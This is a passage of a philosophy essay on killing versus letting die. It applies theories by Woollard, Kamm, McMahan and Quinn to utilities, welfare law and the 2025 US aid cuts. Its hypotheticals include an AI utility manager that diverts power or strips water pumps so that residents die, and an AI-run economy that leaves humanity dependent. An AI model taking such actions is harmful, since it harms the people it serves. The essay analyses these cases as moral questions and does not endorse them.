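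Humans might come to regret this rule, because digital minds can need electricity too. If the minds in the example already exist and will end without the power, then under it they have the same kind of title as the residents, and each needs far less electricity than a resident does. A court that tried to satisfy as many titles as possible would give all the electricity to the digital minds, and residents who kept their heating on would be taking what belonged to those minds. Woollard's rule, though harsh on people who own nothing, protects people who own a little from losing it to claimants who could do more with it.

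Guaranteeing each resident a minimum amount of power would be a sensible compromise. Residents would get the guarantee because they need power, but they would keep it even if someone else needed the power more. That would make it the kind of claim Woollard counts.

### Is the argument circular?

Woollard's account, like McMahan's rule, can be accused of being circular. Suppose someone argues that the manager may not divert the power because that would kill the residents, and that it would be killing because the power belongs to them. Saying that the power belongs to them seems to mean, in large part, that others may not take it, so the argument assumes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cruder form of this mistake, in which killing is defined as worse than letting die, so the question of whether it is worse has only a trivial answer.

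Woollard holds that doing harm is a way of intruding on what belongs to someone. This explains why the distinction between doing and allowing harm involves ownership, but a critic could still doubt that a distinction built this way can justify anything.

A better reply is that ownership doesn't settle what people may do with a thing. Liu notes that someone who takes your car without permission for an urgent trip to hospital wrongs you, even if he is justified in taking it. Conversely, the owner who moves his net only to protect its expensive frame does something terrible with his own property. So "the power is theirs" and "the manager may not take it" are different claims. Similarly, we have to know who owned a bicycle to know whether someone stole it, but "stealing is wrong" is still a substantive claim.

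Ownership alone can explain why the diversion is theft, but not why it is killing. Two kilowatts for a year is 17,520 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $2,600 at 15 cents each. Stealing that much electricity from a factory would be a fairly minor theft, but stealing it from a resident with no other heating would, on Woollard's account, be killing her. The second theft is much worse because the electricity was protecting her body from the cold.

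A critic can still ask why anything should belong to us in Woollard's sense. She argues that if we were protected equally against harm done and harm allowed, our bodies would be at other people's service. This is convincing about bodies but less convincing about power plants, since an owner who has to keep a plant running still has the use of his own body.

Woollard accepts that our authority over external things is weaker. She also says her defence works with any theory of what belongs to whom, so long as some things do belong to us. She thinks many disputes about whether someone did harm or allowed it are really disputes about who owned something. That seems true of the town. Her account can yield a verdict on the manager if we add a theory of property, which it doesn't supply.

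### Changing who owns the power by law

If the law alone determined who a supply belongs to, a legislature could turn killing into letting die. Suppose the residents own the plant, but 1.2 million digital minds vote in the same elections, so humans cast fewer than 1% of the votes. The majority passes a law that transfers all power plants to a public fund. The next day, the fund's manager cuts off the town's electricity and says it is only withdrawing what belongs to the fund.

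Woollard can answer that belonging is a moral concept, so we may have to look beyond the law to find out whose power it is. The vote might also be part of the killing, since Woollard allows that enacting a law can be a link in an unbroken sequence. The legislators would then have helped to kill the residents by removing their protection, even though the manager gave the final command.

This answer is less helpful when the law created the right. Nobody had priority on a regional grid until there were rules about it, and legislatures often change such rules. Taxation and land reform also take things from people who held them lawfully, and some of these changes are just. We therefore need a way to tell a legitimate change from a seizure.

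Woollard says her garden would still be hers if she had to let the council dig it up to maintain public utilities, but such exceptions must be limited enough to leave the owner with real authority. A law that let the majority take electricity from anyone whenever someone else could do more with it would fail this test. It wouldn't make the electricity belong to the digital minds either, because they would have to give it up as soon as more efficient minds came along.

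A law that named certain digital minds as the new owners would pass the test, even if those minds had written it. To rule that out, we would need a further principle, perhaps that a law may not take away people's means of survival without securing a replacement. Cash compensation, which many constitutions require when a government takes property, would not be enough, because the residents have nowhere else to buy power.

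### Welfare benefits as property

American courts have faced a milder version of this problem in deciding whether a welfare benefit is the recipient's property or a gift that the government may stop.

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913. He and his employers paid Social Security taxes for nineteen years, and in 1955 he became eligible for an old-age pension. The next year the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four. It held that workers have no accrued property right in their benefits, because Congress had reserved the power to change the scheme and needed to be able to adapt it. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that no private insurer could treat its paid-up policyholders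 this way.

The legal scholar Charles Reich attacked the decision in *The New Property* (1964). He observed that more and more Americans depended on wealth that the government handed out, such as pensions, licences and contracts. Because the government could attach conditions to this wealth, he compared the people who held it to feudal tenants. He argued that people should have a right to benefits such as unemployment pay and old-age insurance.

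The Supreme Court partly accepted Reich's view in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping welfare payments to people it considered ineligible and giving them a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the city had to hold the hearing first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited. In the Court's opinion, Justice William Brennan cited Reich and suggested that welfare entitlements might be more like property than a gratuity.

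These cases suggest that someone living on a basic income would have good protection against the officials who run the scheme but very little against the legislature. If an AI administrator stopped her payments without a hearing, it would be taking something the law treated as hers. But she would have no right to a hearing if the legislature halved everyone's payments. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), which concerned a general cut to food stamps, the Supreme Court held that the legislative process had given recipients all the process they were due.

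Something similar happened in Alaska, which pays nearly every resident an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, because the legislature had to appropriate the money for the dividend each year.

On Woollard's account, a pension might morally belong to the worker who paid for it, even if Congress may lawfully stop it. If it did belong to him and he starved without it, stopping it would be killing him. A basic income that its recipients haven't paid for is more like the interest on the donor's savings. People who depended on a basic income would be safer if they owned shares in the fund or the power plant than if they had only a promise of payments.

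In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court said that needing a benefit doesn't give a person property in it, which is close to Woollard's view. But need can affect how well the law protects a benefit a person is already entitled to. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability payments before holding a hearing, partly because eligibility for them, unlike eligibility for welfare, didn't depend on being poor. The test from that case weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon 2026) applies the same test to switching off an AI system that has rights.

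### When digital minds lose the power

Suppose a data centre has been running 1.2 million digital minds on 20 megawatts for years. A storm destroys the plant that supplied a nearby town, and the authorities take the data centre's electricity to keep 10,000 people alive. If taking the residents' power for digital minds would be killing, the reverse may seem to be killing too.

Alexander and Simon give a reason to think otherwise. They write about future AI systems that qualify as persons, which they think today's language models do not. They assume that such a system would have a right to go on existing. Deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it would not, as long as its operators kept its current state and its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Suspension would only restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a human's. They compare suspension to dreamless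 sleep, except that a sleeping person still ages.

Alexander and Simon write about dangerous systems, whereas the minds in the data centre have threatened nobody. But their argument relies on the legal principle of proportionality, under which governments must use the least restrictive means that will achieve a legitimate aim, and that principle applies to shortages too. If it takes a year to rebuild the town's plant, the digital minds can be paused until then, or can share a reduced supply by taking turns to run. The residents would die without heat and water for that long, or even with them only every other month. There is therefore a strong case for giving the power to the humans in a temporary shortage, even if each digital life matters as much as a human one. Pausing the minds doesn't kill them if they later resume where they left off.

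A digital mind paused for a year still misses whatever happened in that year, and a human friend may have died in the meantime. Alexander and Simon's claim that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities therefore seems too strong. The loss also depends on how the operators cut the power. Ordinary computer memory loses its contents when the current stops, so a sudden cut would erase everything since the last save. Losing an afternoon this way might be like amnesia. If the operators had never saved the mind, the cut would destroy it.

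When a cut would destroy a mind, what belongs to whom matters again. Woollard holds that a person's body belongs to him for as long as he lives, whatever relationship other people have to it. If a robot's circuits hold its memories and do all its thinking, they seem to be its body. Someone who removed them would kill the robot, even if he had paid for the parts. But a mind in a data centre may share its chips with thousands of others and move between machines, so its hardware is more like something it rents than a body. An owner who took the hardware back when the lease ended would be more like the man who reclaims his coat, and might only let the mind die.

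Alexander and Simon mention that an AI person's right to exist might include access to the energy it needs, just as humans have rights to food and water, though they don't necessarily endorse this. That right would be based on need, so on Woollard's account it would not by itself make the energy belong to the AI person.

The shortage might also be permanent. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion, which makes it hard to say who killed the suspended minds, and when. Suppose an official pauses them, intending to restart them, but every year her successors find that the town still needs the power and leave the minds in storage. A government could end a million lives this way without any official appearing to have killed anyone, because the first official seems only to have put the minds to sleep and each successor seems only to have declined to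 wake them.

McMahan thinks that a man who infects someone and later disconnects him has killed him by infecting him. Similarly, the minds need someone to restart them only because the government paused them. This suggests that if they never run again, the government killed them by pausing them, even though nobody could have known this at the time.

Anyone who pauses a digital mind therefore has a strong reason to make sure it runs again. Alexander and Simon propose regular reviews at which the government might have to justify keeping a system suspended, and suggest it might also have to fund research each year into bringing such systems back safely. If a shortage of electricity caused the suspension, the equivalent would be a duty to build more power plants.

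## Withdrawing support from people who have come to depend on it

A government that pauses a digital mind creates the mind's need for someone to restart it. A supplier can create a need more slowly, and without meaning to, when people give up other ways of supporting themselves because its supply is convenient. If the supplier later withdraws, it matters what those people would have had without its ever coming.

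### Two towns with the same supply

Imagine two towns of 10,000 people, each dependent on 20 megawatts of power from an automated utility. The plateau town began as a camp for flood refugees on high ground where nothing grows. They would have died in their first winter if the utility had not run a line to them. The valley town had farms, wells, wood stoves and a grain store when the utility offered it cheap power. Over thirty years, its residents sold their fields, let the wells silt up and stopped teaching their children to farm. One night the utility's manager cuts the power to both towns with the same command, and everyone in them dies.

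Kamm argues that letting die can be easier to justify than killing because the victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help. This reason fits the plateau well. The plateau's residents would have had nothing without the utility, so it takes away only what it gave them, but the valley's residents would have been alive without it.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross objected that if we count refraining from murder as help, a murderer's victim also loses only what he would have had with the murderer's help. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, answers that a killer can help in this way only if he first threatens something the victim had independently of him. The utility did not threaten the valley, but its owner can't simply count thirty years of power as thirty years of keeping people alive, because the arrival of that power created the need for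 it.

The wording of Kamm's condition causes some trouble here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the condition concerns only the agent's help "at that time". On the night of the command, the valley's residents depend on the utility as completely as the plateau's do, so the condition, taken literally, makes both withdrawals easier to justify.

Kamm's earlier work suggests that she would treat the valley differently. In her doctoral dissertation, *Problems in the Morality of Killing and Letting Die* (1980), she discusses someone who keeps another person alive inside his own body, wants to stop, and can do so only by having that person killed. She argues that the killing is not unjust if the person would have died without the support and has no right to it, but that it would be unjust if the person had needed no support until the supporter took him in. She writes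 that whoever gives someone such a need has to meet it, "even if the person became detached by an act of nature".

Suppose a storm brings down the power lines to both towns. On Kamm's view, the utility must repair the line to the valley, but it owes the plateau only whatever it owes strangers who need rescue. The valley's claim therefore doesn't depend on anyone flipping a switch, so we can explain why its residents have a special complaint without first showing that the utility kills them.

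The utility might once have saved the valley from a famine and offered cheap power only after the farms recovered. Its owner might then say that the residents would all have died long ago without him. Kamm rejects a similar excuse. Someone who has saved a man's life and safely released him can't take him in again when he needs no help, and then kill him on the ground that he would have died without the first rescue.

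Kamm also asks whether a person on life support has a claim to his life because his own organs help keep him alive. She thinks this gives him no extra claim, since his organs only do what they would have done anyway. But a person does gain an extra claim when he and someone else keep something going together and he has put in effort that he could have used profitably elsewhere. The valley's residents wired their houses and built electric pumps with work they could have put into their fields, so they seem to have this kind of claim.

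Real histories are probably mixed. If the old farms could have fed only 6,000 people, and the town grew to 10,000 because of the power, then 4,000 people owe their lives to the utility, though nobody could say which ones.

Kamm distinguishes killings that are unjust to the victim from killings that are impermissible for some other reason. She thinks a person may refuse to spend $1,000 to save a stranger, but that once the person is providing that support, killing the stranger to stop it would be impermissible, though not unjust. So even in the plateau case, a small gain would not justify the utility in cutting off support, at least if doing so counts as killing.

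### Why cutting off the valley is worse

The simplest explanation, that the utility breaks a promise, faces several objections. The utility may have told the residents that they would never need their wells again, but it could have made the same promise to the plateau, and many suppliers promise nothing. Breaking a promise to protect someone also usually makes the failure to help worse without turning letting die into killing, as with the hired lifeguard who stays in his chair.

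A second explanation is that the utility began the harm when it drew people away from their farms and completes it by cutting the power. This could make the withdrawal part of a killing, as when McMahan's man infects someone, keeps him alive and then disconnects him. But the residents gave up the farms themselves, and we often think that when someone makes a free and informed choice, any later harm is less the work of whoever offered it. If the utility planned from the start to cut the power once the farms were gone, the residents' choice was not informed, and the utility killed them much as someone kills a man by telling him thin ice is safe. If it sincerely meant to keep supplying them, its offer was not lethal at the time and gives us little reason to call the later withdrawal a killing.

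Asking who has suffered a harm does not settle the matter. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that a person suffers harm either by losing well-being or by being in a bad state, and that it is more plausible to compare her well-being with what it was before than with what it would otherwise have been. By that comparison, the command harms both towns equally, because both were warm the day before. The thirty years of cheap power harmed nobody if the residents grew richer throughout. The difference between the towns must then lie in what the utility owes them.

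In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests are especially vulnerable to what we do. This explains why the utility owes both towns more than it owes strangers, but not why it owes more to the valley. Goodin bases the responsibility on people's dependence on us, however it came about. To explain the difference, we would have to add that those who make others vulnerable have a stronger duty than those who find them already vulnerable, which is close to Kamm's claim about created needs.

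A utility that neglects this duty fails to protect people, so the duty by itself makes letting them die worse but doesn't turn it into killing. It may be much worse, like a parent's failure to feed a child. Goodin also thought dependence can be objectionable before anyone abuses it, especially when one party can choose whether to provide something the other needs and can't get elsewhere. That suggests the utility should have helped the valley keep some of its wells open.

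### Letting oneself have done harm

The remaining explanation comes from a recent puzzle about people who could still stop their own past acts from killing someone. Suppose a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and her victim will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, her silence is not itself a killing, but it ensures that the poisoning will be one. The philosopher Jason Hanna devised this case, known as *Poisoner*, and Ingmar Persson independently raised the same problem.

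Hanna compares two versions. In the first, the woman can either warn her victim or save several strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn her victim, although someone who can save either one stranger or several should normally save the larger number. So letting oneself have killed seems worse than ordinary letting die. In the second version, several people are about to drink the poisoned tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone trapped on the road. It seems she may not do so, although someone who must kill either one person or several should kill only one. So letting oneself have killed also seems less bad than killing.

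Persson doubts that anyone can defend both judgements. He finds something of "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about other people's. He also asks why our present actions should matter so much more than our past ones.

In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh classes the woman's silence as allowing harm, but argues that it is worse than usual because she has special obligations to people she has wronged. These obligations are stronger than the duty to help strangers, but they don't permit her to kill anyone. Hanna had already rejected this answer because it doesn't seem to cover future harm. For example, a man who will become violent in his sleep ought to buy an expensive drug to prevent it, even if the money could do more good elsewhere, yet he hasn't wronged anyone so far. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we foresee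 wronging, just as someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out.

Her answer to Persson's charge of self-indulgence seems a good one. The woman should warn her victim because she owes it to him, and she would owe it even if she cared nothing for her own record. The answer also extends naturally to the valley, where the residents, unlike the digital minds, can tell the utility that they need the power because of what the utility did.

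Unruh thinks even a blameless poisoner has such obligations, so it may not help the utility that its offer was honest and wronged nobody. If one of the victims had wrongly labelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the woman who used it should still hurry back to the teapot before helping strangers. The comparison isn't perfect, because poison is dangerous whatever happens next, while the offer became dangerous only because the utility later withdrew. If anything, that makes the utility's position worse, since it controls whether its earlier conduct turns out to be harmful.

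The obligation's weight is less clear. The examples set one victim against two or five strangers, but the diversion would sustain 120 digital minds for every resident who dies. Neither Hanna nor Unruh says how many strangers would outweigh one's own victim.

The utility's obligations could also conflict. Suppose it created the 1.2 million minds, which will end without power, and has already diverted the valley's supply to them. The residents can survive for two more days without it. Hanna describes a similar case, in which someone endangers five people and then wrongly saves them by starting a process that will kill another person. She can still stop the process, but then the five will die. Hanna expects defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing to say that the agent must undo her wrong by stopping it. Unruh thinks they could also say that the five are now safe and the agent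 may not put them back in danger. In the valley, the answer Hanna expects seems better. The minds have been safe for only a few hours, and only because the utility took the residents' power. If the utility were allowed to keep any power it had diverted, it would also have a reason to act quickly.

Companies and governments can let themselves have done harm decades after the original decision. Unruh argues that a government that paid for coal-fired power stations could do this fifty years later by failing to limit climate change, even though its members will have changed. By contrast, an interest group that had no part in a city's decision to buy faulty railway switches would merely allow harm if it failed to press the city to replace them. On this view, the utility would keep its obligations to the valley even if the AI system that runs it were replaced.

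### When people choose dependence knowingly

Suppose the valley's residents knew the risk. Their contract allowed the utility to leave on a year's notice, and they voted to sell the fields anyway because the power would make them richer. If the utility gives that notice, it breaks no promise, and the residents have a year to prepare. It is also harder to say that the utility harmed them thirty years ago.

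Their choice doesn't remove every duty. Goodin's principle still applies, because the residents are as vulnerable as if someone had tricked them. Not everyone chose, either, since after thirty years the children and many of the adults would have been born since the vote, and some older residents would have voted against it. Knowing that you will depend on a supplier is also different from agreeing that it may leave you to die. A patient who consents to an operation accepts some risk of death, but doesn't agree to let the surgeon leave halfway through.

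The utility also chose knowingly. Kamm suggests that someone who starts supporting a person, foreseeing how hard it will be to stop, may have to bear a greater burden before he is permitted to end the support. She adds that a good reason for starting, such as saving a life, might offset this added burden. The utility on the plateau could claim such a reason more easily than one that went into the valley to find customers.

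### The law of rescue begun and abandoned

In most American states, people have no general duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue takes on obligations. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, sets out the usual rules for people who begin to help and then stop.

Section 323 covers anyone, paid or unpaid, who undertakes services that he should recognise as necessary to protect another person. He is liable for physical harm caused by his failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk or the harm occurred because the other person relied on him. Section 324 covers someone who takes charge of a helpless person without a duty to do so. He is liable if he stops helping and so leaves that person "in a worse position than when the actor took charge of him".

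These rules separate the two towns much as Kamm does. The plateau's residents are no worse off than when the utility found them, but the valley's residents are far worse off because they gave up their farms in reliance on the power. Under the official comments on section 323, a helper may normally stop whenever he likes, but not if the other person has passed up other help because of him. He must then either stop in a way that creates no unreasonable risk or carry on until he can. The utility would therefore have to supply the valley with power until the residents had wells and crops again, which might take five years.

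In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Stewart* (1930), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to a railway that kept a watchman at a level crossing, though no law required one. The watchman failed to warn a truck in time, and a train hit it. The court held that the railway could not drop the precaution without telling the people who had come to rely on it.

These rules cover compensation and don't settle whether the helper has killed anyone. Criminal law is more relevant to that question. In *Jones v. United States* (1962), another federal appeals court listed the situations in which failing to help someone can be a crime. One is when the defendant voluntarily took over the care of a helpless person and isolated her from anyone else who might have helped. A person who lets someone die in this way can be guilty of manslaughter, so the law may punish letting someone die as a homicide while still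 classing it as an omission.

### Dependence that nobody offered

In both the law and the valley example, people rely on a particular supplier. Kulveit and colleagues describe how all of humanity could become dependent without such a supplier. They observe that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. In their view, the economy serves people largely because people earn money by working and then spend it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may replace human thinking in nearly all tasks.

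Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that let AI systems decide. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and it pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the copy. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, and firms would stop training workers in those skills, which would speed the switch to AI. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete, so people might feel better off while they were losing their ability to earn a living.

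At that stage people could still be rich, living on investments, state benefits or a basic income. They would be in the same position as the valley's residents just before the power went off. Humans fed themselves for their whole history before AI, so if an AI-run economy stopped feeding them, they would generally be losing something it had not given them. They would lose only what it had given them if it withdrew luxuries, or perhaps if it withdrew AI-designed drugs from patients whom nothing else had kept alive.

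Other explanations of the wrong would be harder to apply. Nobody would have promised anything, and no single system would have persuaded people to give up their skills. That would have resulted from the choices of millions of employers, customers and students, most of them human. Goodin's principle would be the easiest to apply, because it assigns responsibility to whoever controls the supply when people need it. It is also implausible that humanity would have accepted the risk knowingly, since most people would have had little real choice. Those who resisted would have lost their customers or jobs to those who did not.

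### The 2025 cuts to American foreign aid

In January 2025 President Donald Trump suspended most American foreign aid, and the State Department ordered organisations to stop work already under way. In March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the government had cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main aid agency. Some life-saving work was officially exempt, but many clinics closed anyway because payments had stopped.

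Daniella Cavalcanti, Davide Rasella and colleagues published the best-known projection of the consequences in *The Lancet* that summer. They compared death rates at different levels of USAID funding in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021, adjusting for other differences, and found that high funding was associated with 15% lower mortality. They then simulated what would happen if funding continued and if the 83% cut lasted until 2030. With the cut, there were about 14 million more deaths (with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

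The figure depends on aid having caused the lower mortality, and on nobody replacing the money. It also treats a cut of 83% of programmes as a cut of 83% of funding. According to a list that the government sent to Congress in March 2025, the cancelled awards were worth about as much as those it kept. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, used spending on each disease and the usual cost of saving a life to estimate that American aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year. The *Lancet* projection comes to about 2.3 million deaths a year, which is believable for a near-total cut but probably too high for the one that took place.

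Evidence from 2025 showed that the US aid cuts did real damage, but it didn't give a reliable total. Reuters reported that some kinds of HIV testing in South Africa had fallen by about a fifth by April. Save the Children said that at least five children with cholera had died in South Sudan while walking to distant clinics after nearer ones closed. In November, a tracker run by Brooke Nichols, a mathematical modeller at Boston University, showed about 600,000 deaths, a figure calculated from lost funding rather than counted. The Gates Foundation estimated in December that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. Other governments had cut aid too, so not all of that rise was due to the United States. The US cuts also halted the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poor countries rely on to measure how many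 children die.

Elon Musk, who had led the administration's cost-cutting, wrote in March that nobody had died because of a brief pause in aid. Bill Gates told the *Financial Times* in May that the picture of "the world's richest man killing the world's poorest children" was not pretty. Rubio told Congress the same month that no children were dying on his watch. He had said earlier that the United States was not the government of the world. The shutdown had "already killed hundreds of thousands", according to the title of a *New Yorker* article by Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had run USAID's global health work.

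Musk's claim was about the facts, and it is not credible. Rubio's remark about the government of the world raises the moral question, because it implies that a country that stops giving aid merely lets people die. Kamm's account supports that view for many recipients. An HIV patient who would have had no drugs without American money is like a resident of the plateau, because if he dies when the money stops, he loses only what American help was giving him.

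Others had given something up. Chunling Lu and colleagues found in *The Lancet* in 2010 that for every dollar donors gave a government for health, the government cut its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Where that happened, patients lost a health service that their own country might have paid for, as the valley lost its farms. But the same study found that aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government spending, and the United States sent much of its health aid through such organisations. American aid therefore probably displaced less government spending than the first figures suggest.

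The valley residents' complaint applies most clearly to people in medical trials. Women in South Africa volunteered to test a ring, worn inside the body, that was meant to prevent both HIV and pregnancy. When the trial was ordered to stop, some of them still had the ring in place and needed a doctor to remove it, a need the trial had created.

The speed of the cuts is harder to defend than the decision to spend less. Even if the United States could have justifiably ended its aid over several years, it stopped work within days, before health ministries could order drugs or hire staff. By the standard of section 323, it failed to take reasonable care towards people who relied on the service, although the section was not written for foreign policy. On most accounts that let a provider withdraw its own aid, this failure makes the deaths a much worse case of letting die. Quinn's test gives Gates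 more support, because officials acted to stop programmes that were already running.

Gates could also question whether the officials were withdrawing aid that they had provided. Congress had approved the money, and aid organisations sued, arguing that the president could not refuse to spend it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while the litigation continued. If Congress was the provider and the officials defied it, then on McMahan's view they were more like a hospital employee who switches off a ventilator without the doctors' permission than a donor who changes his mind.

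## Letting infrastructure decay and dismantling it

A utility can cut off a town's electricity with one command, but a water supply can also fail slowly because nobody repairs it. Suppose the utility owns the waterworks that supply the town's 10,000 residents, and the robots that maintain the waterworks. Its AI manager wants more machinery for the digital minds in its data centre. It could stop repairing the waterworks, which would then break down in about a year. It could send the repair robots to the data centre, with the same result. It could strip working pumps for parts, and the taps would run dry that day. Or it could have built the waterworks to shut down every month unless it renewed them, and then let a renewal lapse. The residents have no other water, so they die in every case.

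### Where the accounts part

Nearly everyone would say that a manager that only stops repairs lets the residents die. This should follow even from the critique *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, which holds that people who switch off a life-support machine they own cause the patient's death. According to the critique, a man in a blizzard who stays in his shelter but stops feeding the fire lets himself die, but he causes his own death if he walks out into the storm, as Captain Oates did on Scott's expedition to the South Pole. Stopping repairs is like neglecting the fire, and stripping the pumps is like walking into the storm.

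We might still say that neglect caused the breakdown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most widely accepted theories of causation imply that failing to water a houseplant causes it to die. An inquiry can therefore find that neglect caused deaths without finding that anyone killed the victims.

Sending the robots away is harder to classify because the answer depends on what they would have done otherwise. If they mend pumps only when told to, they are like power that the manager reallocates every hour, and under Quinn's test the manager lets the residents die by sending the robots elsewhere. But if the robots would have kept mending the pumps until someone stopped them, the order to leave interrupts a rescue, and under Quinn's test it is a killing. Bennett's account, based on how much of the behaviour open to an agent would have led to the harm, divides the cases the same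 way.

The accounts disagree most about stripping the pumps. Quinn and Bennett count it as killing, while Foot would probably say that it only removes an obstacle to thirst. Woollard suggests in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) that removing a barrier in use can be part of a fatal sequence unless the barrier consists of the remover's own resources. The utility owns the pumps, so on her view it lets the residents die. McMahan's rule for withdrawing aid gives the same answer unless the pumps are self-sustaining.

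On Quinn's view, a timer set to cut the current to working pumps is like the train that his passenger declines to stop. A manager that leaves the timer running because it wants the pumps off seems to kill the residents, whereas it only lets them die if the pumps stop because their fuel tank is empty.

| Account | Stops repairs | Sends the robots away | Strips the pumps | Lets the works lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
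| Foot | Letting die | Letting die | Probably letting die | Letting die |
| Quinn | Letting die | Killing, if they would have carried on | Killing | Killing, if a device stops the pumps and the manager wants it to |
| Bennett | Letting die | Killing, if they would have carried on | Killing | Letting die |
| McMahan | Letting die | Letting die | Letting die, unless the pumps are self-sustaining | Letting die |
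| Woollard | Letting die | Letting die | Letting die | Letting die |

If the residents owned the pumps, McMahan and Woollard would both say that stripping the pumps was killing. Ownership would protect the residents much less against neglect, because it wouldn't give them a claim to anyone else's labour. As with the hired lifeguard, a repair contract would make the neglect wrong but wouldn't make it killing.

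### The neighbour's furnace

Quinn's best-known example of neglect is an objection to Foot. A man has always fired up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. He never promised to, but he intends to continue. Then five equally close and needy friends face an emergency far away. He can save them only by leaving at once, but if he leaves, his neighbour will freeze to death.

Quinn thinks the man clearly lets his neighbour die, but he thinks Foot can't explain why this counts as letting die, because there was no existing threat for the man to allow. The neighbour wasn't freezing before the emergency, or even in danger of freezing in any familiar sense. Quinn adds that if the neighbour was in danger, part of the danger was what the man might fail to do.

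Samuel Rickless replies that there was a threat all along. The weather was getting worse, and the neighbour was vulnerable to cold and couldn't light the furnace himself. The man held this threat off until he was called away. The same reply works for the town, where pumps wear out and people need water every day, whatever the manager does.

Woollard agrees with Rickless's verdict but thinks he dismisses Quinn's point too quickly. Even if the timing of the threat doesn't matter, Foot's defenders have to explain why the man's failure to come isn't part of the sequence that kills the neighbour. They could stipulate that a death that follows from a failure to help always continues an earlier threat. But Quinn had already objected that this makes inaction the fundamental idea, which is Quinn's account rather than Foot's.

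Woollard tentatively answers that the man is relevant to the death only through something he didn't do, and that he removes no barrier. Suppose instead that the neighbour's tank still holds six hours' worth of oil, and the man siphons it off for the drive to his friends. If the oil is the neighbour's, Woollard's condition implies that the man kills him, even though the neighbour would have frozen later that night anyway. The difference between neglecting the water works and stripping them can be just as small when the pumps are nearly worn out.

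### How long aid has to last

McMahan's rule depends on whether working aid is self-sustaining, but almost everything needs upkeep eventually. A pump might need fuel after a day, a filter might clog after a year, and a good pipe might leak after fifty years. If aid counts as self-sustaining only when it never needs upkeep, hardly any aid does, and a utility that digs up a new pipe merely lets its customers die. But if aid counts whenever it needs nothing at this moment, even a pump with an hour's fuel left is self-sustaining.

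In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing and allowing harm, Frances Howard-Snyder suggests that whether withdrawing aid is killing or letting die depends on how we count actions. If someone writes a cheque that could save a life and then tears it up, the two steps together seem equivalent to never writing it, but tearing it up can look like killing if we consider it alone. She thinks it is somewhat arbitrary whether we count one action or two. Our choice depends on how much time passed, whether the same person took both steps, and whether the aid was self-sustaining.

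On this view, the difference is a matter of degree. A utility that installs a pump on Monday and removes it on Tuesday has hardly given the town anything, whereas removing a pump after fifty years looks like a separate act. This describes our reactions well, but it makes it hard to see why so much should depend on whether we call the removal killing or letting die, since how we prefer to group the utility's actions can't determine whether it needs an overwhelming justification.

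A better approach is to ask how long the waterworks would last without further work from the manager. Suppose they would last 400 days. If the manager stops repairs today, the residents have water for those 400 days, but if it strips the pumps today, they have none. They needed nothing more from the manager to get that water, but would have needed its help for any water after that. Stripping the pumps therefore removes protection that was already in place and also ends the help that would have extended it.

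These two losses differ in kind, while how long the works would have lasted is a matter of degree. For 10,000 people, 400 days adds up to about 11,000 years of life, and a single day to about 27. The approach also fits Kamm's view that people have a weaker claim to life that depends on the agent's help at the time. A pump that will run for 400 days exists because of the manager's past efforts, but it needs no help from the manager now.

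The approach implies that stripping a pump with even one day left in it is killing, since killing someone who would have died tomorrow is still killing. One might object to this implication, but it seems acceptable. If Kamm is right, such a killing might be almost as easy to justify as letting die, because the victims lose only one day of life that they would have had without further help. McMahan would resist the approach. He wouldn't count the pumps as self-sustaining, however long they lasted, because the utility could use their metal for something else.

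Woollard's view is less favorable to the provider if the residents own the pumps. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, she argues that someone who removes a victim's own barrier keeps a harmful sequence going, because the barrier would have stopped it without any contribution from that person. Pumps that belong to the residents but depend on the utility's robots don't quite fit this description, because they would stop the harm without help for only 400 days. The argument therefore seems to cover those days but not the years after.

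### Supplies designed to lapse

If it matters how long aid lasts unattended, a provider could try to avoid being a killer by building things that don't last. Israel allows something similar for ventilators. A committee that prepared Israel's law on dying patients wanted to respect patients' wishes while keeping the traditional Jewish distinction between withdrawing treatment and withholding it. According to *Timers on ventilators*, the committee's philosophical subcommittee, chaired by Asa Kasher, proposed treating a decision not to continue "discrete" treatment as withholding.

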